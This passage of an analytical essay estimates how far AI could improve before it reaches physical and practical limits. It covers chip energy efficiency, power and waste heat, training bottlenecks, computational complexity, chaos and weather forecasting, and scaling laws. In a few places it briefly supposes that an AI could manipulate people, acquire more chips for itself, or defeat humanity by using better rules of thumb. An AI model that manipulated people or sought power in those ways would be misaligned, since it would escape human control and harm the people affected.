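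The real GPT-6 probably used much less. The same comparison puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before GPT-6, so the trend implies about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6. The first step then falls to 3.8, the range to 7.8–13.8 and the midpoint to 10.8. This is an extrapolation, and a single model can fall well off the trend. But a tenfold error in GPT-6's training compute would shift the total by only one order of magnitude, so even a bad guess would not change the total much.

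Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that GPT-6 and a person end up equally capable. A model that has learned from text in hundreds of languages and every academic field has used part of its computation to gain breadth that no person has, which would make the true gap in efficiency smaller. If the model still lacks things that people learn easily, the gap is larger. The second assumption is the range of 4 to 10 for learners better than the brain, which accounts for more than half of the total although nobody has ever observed such a learner.

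### Chips

For chip technology Forethought gives two figures, one for the present kind of chip and one for the Landauer limit.

The lower figure, about 2 orders of magnitude, comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly every chip sold today. Ho and colleagues estimate its efficiency limit by adding up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires for one operation on four-bit numbers. Nobody knows the best achievable values, so they use ranges. An operation might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors, each using 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the wire for each transistor might be 12.5 to 190 nanometres long. They vary the voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 in today's chips.

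Repeated random draws from these ranges give a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The circuitry of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performed 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 207. The paper's summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 for this factor.

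Newer chips have not used up much of that room. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt data centre that holds 40,000 of its Rubin chips. In training, the site can perform up to 7 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The limit that Ho and colleagues found is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ per joule for eight-bit numbers, about 170 times higher. This comparison slightly understates Rubin's efficiency, because the 100 megawatts also power the cooling and the network. At the growth rate reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), efficiency would take about 16 years to rise by a factor of 207. Counting from 2023, present chip technology would reach its limit around 2039, or between 2035 and 2044 if the factor is between 50 and 1,000.

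The higher figure, 6, comes from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower.

The figure of ten erasures is the weak point. Forethought offers it as a limit for non-reversible computers, but an ordinary eight-bit multiplier erases about 320 bits. At that rate, the room shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 5. If erasing each bit also takes fifty times the Landauer minimum energy, as Cannell estimates, the room shrinks to 3.3. Reaching 6 would require circuits that operate mostly reversibly, and fully reversible computers could go beyond that, according to the note.

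### Power and waste heat

Forethought calls its third part "chip production", but it measures electricity. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's supply, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI uses about 0.1–0.3% of the total. This share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

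The factor of 3,000 is very generous because it would require covering about half the Earth's surface with solar panels. The world's electricity supply averages about 3.5 × 10¹² watts, and 3,000 times that is about 10¹⁶. Panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight reaching them would produce about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts if they covered the whole planet, including the oceans. Covering 1% of the planet, an area about half the size of the Sahara, would multiply today's electricity by about 55. Using 55 instead of 3,000, power on Earth contributes 3.7 orders of magnitude. Using that power for AI would also require manufacturing enough chips.

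Other sources of energy would need less land, but the heat they add to the Earth would limit their use. Almost all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 240 watts per square metre, and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount back into space. If people release additional heat, the surface warms until it radiates that away too.

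Climate scientists' central estimates imply that each extra watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8°C, though the true figure could be a third higher or lower. The figures below combine this estimate with the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres.

| Heat released | Watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.03°C |
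| Enough for a tenth of a degree | 6 × 10¹³ | 0.05% | 0.1°C |
| Enough for one degree | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5% | 1°C |
| AI at 300,000 times its share in the estimate | up to 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5% | nearly 5°C |

AI is far below this limit. The top of Forethought's range comes to about 10¹⁰ watts, and demand has grown quickly since 2025. If we suppose that it has tripled, AI could use about 2,000 times as much power as it does now before its heat warmed the planet by a tenth of a degree, and 20,000 times as much before it caused a full degree of warming. At 2,000 times its current power, AI would use three times as much energy as all of humanity does today.

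The limit applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the surface, such as energy from coal, gas, uranium or fusion, or power beamed down from space. Wind turbines and solar panels mostly divert energy that would have turned into heat anyway. But solar panels also absorb some sunlight that the surface would have reflected. Over a bright desert, this extra sunlight can be about as much as they turn into electricity, while over the dark ocean it is very little. For AI in the near future, the heat itself matters far less than the carbon dioxide from gas and coal power stations, which keeps trapping heat long after the fuel has burned.

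### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, reach a much more alarming conclusion. They argue that heat will push the Earth past a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that uncontrolled growth of AI could cut this to four or five. Their calculation has three steps:

1. The Earth is 0.3°C below 1.5°C of warming, and each degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. The remaining margin is therefore about 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
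2. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it radiates, and the difference, its energy imbalance, adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 6.5 years.

The division is correct, but the imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap heat that would otherwise escape. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are its main cause, yet their equation sets it equal to human waste heat plus AI's waste heat minus whatever AI saves. All human energy use releases about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of heat a year, less than 3% of the imbalance. AI running at 3 × 10¹⁰ watts would account for about one part in 23,000 of it.

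The extrapolation also overstates warming. It implies that the surface warms by 0.46°C per decade, while the recent trend is closer to 0.25°C. One reason is that the ocean carries much of the heat downwards, so the same amount of heat does not always warm the surface equally. Zhu and Zhu say their heat capacity mainly describes the ocean's upper mixed layer, but 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree corresponds to more than 300 metres of water, several times the usual depth of that layer. They also call a constant imbalance the ideal case, but the imbalance would shrink if greenhouse gas concentrations stopped rising, because the surface radiates more as it warms.

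The date is not absurd, since many climate scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C around 2030, partly because the planet is already warmer than the calculation assumes. But warming would pass that mark without any AI. Governments chose 1.5°C as a target, and the damage grows with each further fraction of a degree. Ecosystems are not known to collapse all at once at that point.

AI's heat would shorten the countdown from 6.5 years to five only if it averaged about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts over those five years, ten times humanity's current energy use. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If AI's power use grew that fast for five years, with no gain in efficiency, it would reach about 3 × 10¹² watts, roughly one-seventieth of the required average.

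### Computing in orbit

Moving data centres into space would take their heat off the Earth. Zhu and Zhu dismiss the idea in one sentence, arguing that a vacuum is a poor place to lose heat and that launches use too much energy. Neither objection is very strong as physics.

A spacecraft can lose heat only by radiation. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 830 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 12 hectares of radiator, or somewhat more because the radiator also absorbs heat from the Earth. That is a large structure to build in orbit, but it is smaller than the data centre's solar panels, which would cover about 29 hectares if they converted a quarter of the sunlight to electricity.

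Today's rockets burn very roughly 4 × 10⁸ joules of fuel for each kilogram they put into orbit. If the equipment weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it uses, launching it takes about 5% as much energy as it will consume in five years. The price of the launch is a more serious obstacle than the heat.

In a suitable orbit, panels receive almost constant sunlight and produce at least five times as much energy as the same panels on the ground. The operator needs no land and no connection to a power grid. Only answers come back to Earth, and a radio signal carries hardly any heat. (Beaming the electricity down to computers on the ground would lose this advantage.)

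An orbital data centre needs the same chips as any other, from the same factories, and the chips do no more operations per joule in orbit. For the next several years, orbital data centres could ease a shortage of power but not of chips. Technicians cannot easily replace a chip that fails, and radiation makes failures more common. Signals between satellites usually have further to travel than signals inside a building, which matters for training one large model but much less for running many separate copies.

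Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude require computing in space on a far larger scale. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth. Panels at the Earth's distance would have to cover 2.8 × 10²³ square metres to catch all of it. Even at one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh nearly as much as Mercury. The structure could not work as one tightly connected computer, because light would take more than sixteen minutes to cross it.

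We can now put the revised figures next to the originals. They leave out the Sun.

| Part of the estimate | Forethought, orders of magnitude | With less generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10.8 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 3.3 to 5 |
| Power on Earth | 5 | 3.7 |
| Total | 23 | about 18 to 20 |

If no learner can be better than the brain, the software figure falls by another seven orders of magnitude. That still leaves about eleven, or a factor of a hundred billion. Only a very large mistake in these calculations would bring the hard limits down to the level of present systems.

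### Limits that come sooner

Developers will meet practical limits long before any of these. Several of the practical limits restrict how large a single training run can be, partly because of how training works.

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model's internal numbers, and share the results. The next step cannot begin until all the chips have finished. Adding chips gives each one a smaller piece of the batch, so it calculates for less time, but the chips still have to exchange data. Past some point, they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

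Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that data movement begins to limit training runs at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, runs reach a "latency wall", where the unavoidable delays in each step add up to all the time available. For example, if each step took at least one second, a 90-day run could have no more than 7.8 million steps, however many chips the developer owned. Developers might get past both limits by training in fewer steps with much larger batches, but only if models still learn well from them.

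Data could run short as well. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. With images, video and audio added, Epoch AI expects enough data by 2030 for training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of this data is good enough to use. AI-generated data could add to the supply.

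Money is another constraint. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that keeping up the present pace would require a training system costing $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post considers the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI becomes much more useful by then. If spending stopped rising, the computing power of these systems would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the growth of the six years from 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

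If we start from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026 and multiply by five each year, the trend reaches these limits as follows.

| Limit | Size of run in FLOP | When the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data between chips | 2 × 10²⁸ | mid-2027 |
| What a $140 billion system could train | 5 × 10²⁸ | early 2028 |
| Low estimate of available data | 6 × 10²⁸ | early 2028 |
| Largest run thought feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | late 2028 |
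| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | late 2031 |

The 2026 starting point is a guess, but if it were ten times smaller, every date would be delayed by less than a year and a half. These limits are half an order of magnitude to three and a half orders of magnitude above the starting point, while the hard limits are well over ten orders above it. AI could therefore be close to one kind of limit and have hardly begun to approach another.

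The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles in Epoch AI's forecast. To finish the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days on Rubin chips running at a fifth of their capacity, a developer would need about 17 gigawatts. That is the power of some 165 of the 100-megawatt sites in NVIDIA's figures, all working on one model. Several companies are building sites of a gigawatt or more, but nobody has a 17-gigawatt site.

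Chip supply is growing fast, though more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's TPU chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. The third-quarter chips alone would need about a gigawatt of power. Across the industry, the computing power sold is growing 2.5 times a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs is growing five times a year. So the share of new chips that goes into the largest run doubles every year. If that share were 2% now, it would pass 100% in less than six years.

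AI chips also can't ship without high-bandwidth memory. The data centre in NVIDIA's specifications holds 12 petabytes of it, about 300 gigabytes for each chip. Three companies make nearly all the world's supply, and new plants take years to build. A memory shortage can therefore delay a company that has both the money and the chip design, though it doesn't set a permanent ceiling.

Electricity also sets a minimum price for computation. Ho and colleagues calculate that in 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if manufacturers gave chips away, computation would become only about eleven times cheaper. If those chips also reached the efficiency limit, it would become another 207 times cheaper. So with electricity at the same price and present chip technology, a dollar could eventually buy at most a little over 2,000 times as much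 computation as it did in 2023.

### Whether chips have stopped improving

Dettmers thinks the industry will achieve little of that factor of 207. His December 2025 argument starts with memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and as transistors shrink, multiplying becomes more efficient much faster than fetching does. A chip keeps its data in several memories made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower only because the signals have further to go. Dettmers says memory now fills almost the whole chip. Designers could add more multipliers but could not supply them with data.

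Dettmers argues that chip performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that the gains since then came from one-time improvements. Designers added tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, and put faster memory next to the processor. They also shortened the numbers to 16 bits, then 8, then 4. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, so there is little room to shorten them further. Dettmers expects one more source of gains, better connections between chips within a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

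Figures for the newest chips partly support his view. At sixteen bits, the Rubin data centre performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule by NVIDIA's figures, hardly more than the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The H100 figure leaves out cooling and networking, so the chip itself has improved more than this comparison suggests, perhaps twofold. But at 40% a year, efficiency would have risen almost fourfold between 2022 and 2026. At four bits, the same site performs 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule when running a trained model. Much of the available improvement therefore comes from using shorter numbers, as he says.

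His claim about 2018 is harder to defend. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this gives it 37 times the performance per dollar. A peak in 2018 appears only if one leaves out the features that people were paying for. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also reports that 16-bit performance per chip has risen by 36% a year without help from shorter number formats, although chips have become more expensive.

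Dan Fu argues that developers use their chips poorly. According to Together AI's summary of his reply, leading training runs often get only about 20% of the arithmetic the chips could do, and systems that answer users' questions often get less than 10%. He adds that current models were built on older hardware, so the effects of the newest clusters have yet to appear. Chip use cannot exceed 100%, so better use could speed up training by a factor of five at most. For running models, the possible gain is more than tenfold. Gains of this size would be worth a great deal to a company, but they amount to only about one order of magnitude.

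Dettmers and Fu debated this in January 2026 on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers again stressed that moving data limits performance and Fu that much capacity goes unused. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a chip that sits idle 80% of the time may be waiting for memory, which is the problem Dettmers describes. They disagree about whether engineers can do much about it. Epoch AI found that in the year to late 2026, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while their raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power therefore did almost 1.8 times as much useful work as a year earlier. This gain may come partly from faster memory and partly from better software, but it suggests that the waiting can be reduced.

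Dettmers also compares machines with brains. He says human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support larger brains in both herself and her child. That may be true of people, but it is weak evidence about the limits of machines, because a brain runs on 20 watts and a 100-megawatt data centre has five million times as much power.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, software could keep improving. He argues that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is close to physically optimal, meaning that it moves and combines information about as efficiently as hardware allows. But that argument doesn't cover how much a model learns from each operation, and the comparison with the brain suggests that training could become thousands of times more efficient in this respect. Dettmers himself points out that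 Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies, have come close to the best models with far fewer resources, and he thinks companies like them might overtake the leaders through research alone.

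## Problems that stay hard whatever the hardware: complexity and chaos

Better hardware helps very little with some problems, because each small increase in a problem's size multiplies the work. Other problems are hard to forecast because a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is worthless. Both difficulties come from mathematics and would remain even for a computer at the physical limits, so several writers have argued that they tightly limit what AI can do.

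### When each step doubles the work

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no decisions and knows no better method than trying every combination. Two decisions give four combinations, three give eight, and *n* give 2^*n*, so the work grows exponentially, doubling with each extra decision.

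A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time. Other problems benefit far more from the added speed. The table is based on an old computer that could solve problems up to size 20.

| How the work grows with size *n* | Largest size with a million times more computation |
|---|---|
| *n* | 20,000,000 |
| *n*² | 20,000 |
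| *n*³ | 2,000 |
| 2^*n* (trying every combination of *n* decisions) | about 40 |
| *n*! (trying every order of *n* items) | 24 |

Today's systems may have room to improve by 18 to 20 orders of magnitude, but using all of that improvement for a search of this kind would add only 60 to 66 decisions. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, could check every combination of at most 193 decisions in a year.

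Trying every combination is often a poor method. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The number of possible routes grows explosively as cities are added, so checking them all is impractical for long lists. Clever programs do much better, but nobody has found a method that avoids explosive growth in computing time for every possible list. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

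### The argument that complexity caps AI

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen sets out the full argument before attacking it. The argument is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to these hard classes, and nobody can solve more than small instances of them. Even the best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than those we can solve, and earn a slightly larger reward, which makes little difference in the long run. On this view, AI will change little, however many AIs there are.

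The writer Ramez Naam, whom Branwen quotes, supports the argument with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computation than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Naam suspects that designing intelligence is similar. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design a system only √2, or about 1.4, times as capable as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own ability.

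Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort. Naam also assumes a fixed supply of computation in his calculations. If each gain in intelligence takes more computation than the last, progress slows on a fixed budget, but an AI that can obtain more chips is not limited to that budget.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, similarly argues that people who work on hard problems need never fear a lack of work, because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. But his examples of what AI does well, chess and Go, are hard in the same mathematical sense, and computers beat every human player at both without having solved either game.

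### Ways around a hard problem

Complexity results usually describe the worst case, which may be rare in practice. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Branwen also cites a planning program from 2012 that solved a problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into that form.

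An approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Chemists also rely on approximations. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold, although Naam uses protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem.

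Sometimes people can change the problem instead. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor that the robot can always use to locate itself.

Encryption is the clearest case where the first two of these escapes fail. Its designers try to make typical cases as hard as the worst ones, and a key that is almost right opens nothing. Trying every 256-bit key would take Lloyd's computer about seven billion billion years, even at one key per operation. But the difficulty of guessing keys does not by itself keep a message secret. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe many ways in which the NSA, the American electronic spying agency, gets round encryption, including planting hardware in computers on their way to customers, stealing keys and tapping the cables between data centres.

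Complexity theory also leaves out how fast a particular machine runs, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Branwen adds that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up computation by several orders of magnitude, perhaps enough to double the size of a solvable problem or increase it tenfold. That is right when the work grows as the square or cube of the problem's size. But when each extra unit of size doubles the work, a thousandfold gain in speed adds only about ten units, so Branwen's argument is weak for the hardest problems.

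The argument also depends on small improvements bringing small rewards, which is often false where people compete. Suppose a delivery company takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million. If better routing software cuts its costs by 1.5%, its profit rises from $3 million to almost $4.5 million. The company can spend the difference on lower prices or more vans and pull further ahead of its rivals each year. If its rivals buy the same software, customers get most of the benefit, but the effect is still larger than you would expect from a 1.5% saving.

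Branwen's broadest comparison is with animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet people, unlike cats, have remade much of the Earth's surface. The comparison is loose, because people also have hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Still, in this case diminishing returns to computation did not keep the effects small.

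None of this shows that AI's effects will be large. Branwen concludes that complexity theory proves at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. He says that finding a tighter limit requires studying particular tasks and what better performance on them would bring.

### Chaos and the pinball table

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting conditions grow exponentially. Its rules may be simple and deterministic, so that someone who knew the starting conditions exactly could work out everything that followed, but nobody can measure those conditions exactly.

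Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos puts provable ceilings on some abilities, whatever the intelligence of the agent. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group's work on chaos includes an example from pinball, simplified so that a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 centimetres. The example follows two balls that start side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart:

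1. Because the disk is curved, the balls strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*.
2. Bouncing doubles the difference, so the balls leave on paths that spread apart at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the launcher is accurate to the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Predicting each further bounce requires at least five times the precision. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, about three bounces can be predicted, and making it a million times more accurate adds only eight or nine.

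The example treats the width of an atom as the best precision physics allows, which is too pessimistic. For a real pinball of about 80 grams, quantum mechanics permits a precision nearer to 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But that would add only ten bounces, so the mistake makes little difference to the argument.

### Where the ceilings might be

Heninger and Johnson accept that AI could greatly outperform people at many tasks, and that the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often the ball goes left, are often predictable even when single events are not. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

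Their main examples are the weather and the human brain. They say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atom-sized differences into different behaviour, although single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the whole brain does amplify these differences, they think a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate, because it could not foresee every reaction. Simulating a brain on a computer might also be much harder, because the simulation would have to include proteins or even atoms.

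Both of these claims about the brain are weaker than the mathematics behind them. A manipulator who talks to someone every day doesn't need to foresee all their reactions, because he can watch them and adjust. A simulated brain would be useful if it thought as well as the original, even if its thoughts soon differed. If the brain's chaos acts only as a source of randomness, a random number generator could replace it.

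### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Three years later, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. Small errors grow faster than large ones because small features, such as individual clouds, change much faster than storms or high-pressure systems.

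This makes the weather harder to predict than the pinball. With the pinball, each fivefold gain in precision lets us predict one more bounce, and enough precision would let us predict any number of bounces. If errors grow faster the smaller they are, each improvement adds less time than the last, and the total may be finite. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the practical limit at about ten days and found that starting data ten times more accurate would add up to five more. As an illustration, if each further tenfold improvement added half as much time as the one before, all the improvements together, including the first, could never add more than ten days, so the forecast would have a maximum range.

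According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), AI models have since beaten the best physics-based models at weather forecasts of up to ten days, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. They learn from about forty years of weather records. An earlier estimate put the records needed at 10³⁰ years, but it assumed that a forecaster would look for a close match in past weather.

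*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The records leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air, so an AI model learns their average effect on large weather systems but not how they amplify errors. To test this, the researchers used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained on complete data behaved more like the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of those from a model trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

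They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI forecasting system. The version that forecasts in one-day steps was useful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps was useful for only 2.0 days. The Pangu-Weather result is less clear, because a model that takes 24 times as many steps can also add more errors of its own.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) make a bolder claim in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, another AI model, on past dates, compared its forecasts with the weather that followed, and worked backwards to find small changes in the starting conditions that would have reduced the error. Across 732 starting times in 2020, these changes cut ten-day errors by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for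 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Some of the changes to those conditions also seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They argue that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable on large scales, and that fast-growing small errors may matter less than meteorologists thought.

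That may be right, but AI models are unreliable evidence about how small errors grow. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models and concluded that such models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth. Their evidence is also limited, since they used a single starting date and the clearest failure was in one model.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather* reports a much higher theoretical limit. Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth imagine a forecaster who knows the atmosphere and its laws perfectly but cannot know the quantum state of incoming sunlight. They calculate that this uncertainty would spread through the whole atmosphere in about 129 days, based on how long sunlight takes to replace the atmosphere's energy. If tiny disturbances grow faster than that, the real limit is lower.

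Some forecasts can reach further ahead by predicting less detail. CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts* reports that researchers at MIT have used AI to correct the errors of existing models two to six weeks ahead. The system estimates whether a week will be warmer or wetter than usual, rather than whether it will snow on a particular day. Judah Cohen, a climate scientist who worked on it, calls its accuracy "modest".

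*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) divides the errors of AI forecasts into those that come from uncertain starting data and those that come from a faulty model. Greater intelligence can reduce model errors directly, but reducing errors from the starting data also requires more or better instruments. Chaos determines how many days those instruments add to the forecast.

### Acting without a long forecast

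Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, and keep it away from the disks as much as they can, rather than trying to predict its twelfth bounce. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its pinball example but still concludes that chaos limits a player's ability. Critics replied that the example shows a limit on prediction but not on the score, which a skilled player can keep raising until they get tired.

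Frequent correction greatly reduces the precision needed. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and aim it to within a millimetre. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next disk, and then the player would correct it again. Millimetre precision could keep the ball going indefinitely this way, while atomic precision without corrections lasts 12 bounces.

The correction can be simple if it is fast. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down quickly enough, without any measurement or prediction. In experimental fusion reactors, control systems adjust magnetic fields to hold a turbulent gas that would otherwise escape almost at once. Chaos can even help a controller, because a small push in the right place has a large effect later.

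Controlling an unstable system requires measuring it often and being able to push it in time, which is harder when an opponent is pushing back. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, John von Neumann said in a lecture around 1950 that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones, though Branwen notes that the wording may be Dyson's own. The lecture was about the weather, which nobody has learned to control in the 75 years since.

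When control fails, an agent can often choose a plan that does not depend on the forecast. A government can strengthen sea walls or stop subsidising houses on the shore without knowing the date of the next hurricane. People built cities and reached the Moon despite chaos. Chaos will keep AI near the human level only if people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world or AI cannot use the ones they have missed, and the mathematics of chaos does not imply either.

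### Which tasks have a ceiling

The firmest limits apply when an agent must give one exact answer and cannot gather more information or correct its course. An agent that only needs a good result usually has other options.

| Task with a ceiling | What limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a well-made 256-bit key by trying them all | The number of keys | Stealing the key or exploiting faulty software |
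| Finding the very shortest route for any list of cities | Explosive growth in the worst case, if the usual conjecture is true | Routes within a fraction of a percent of the best |
| Predicting the thirtieth bounce of an untouched pinball | Error that grows fivefold per bounce | Steering the ball, or keeping it away from the disks |
| Forecasting rain at a given place and hour six months ahead | Fast-growing errors in the atmosphere | Estimating the odds and preparing for either outcome |

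Political and economic events are harder to classify. Chaos may well make some of them unpredictable, but nobody has measured how fast errors grow in an election campaign, as one can for a pinball. The evidence therefore has to come from forecasters' track records.

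## Whether more intelligence keeps paying

Chaos limits prediction, but we can't infer from it how many predictable patterns people have missed that a cleverer agent could use. A similar question for every task is whether an agent keeps gaining as it becomes cleverer than people. Writers often conflate the two parts of this question, which are how much capability a developer gets from extra computation and how much a more capable system improves the results.

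Returns to computation can diminish steeply when measured by test scores but not when measured by profit. Suppose a system's score rises by one point each time its developer uses ten times as much computation, and each point multiplies the developer's profit by ten. Doubling the computation would then double the profit. If each point instead added $1 million to profit, scores would rise with computation exactly as before, but each additional million dollars would take ten times as much computation as the last.

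### What computation adds to capability

Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The loss is the average penalty.

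Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls as a power law in computation, with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2²⁰).

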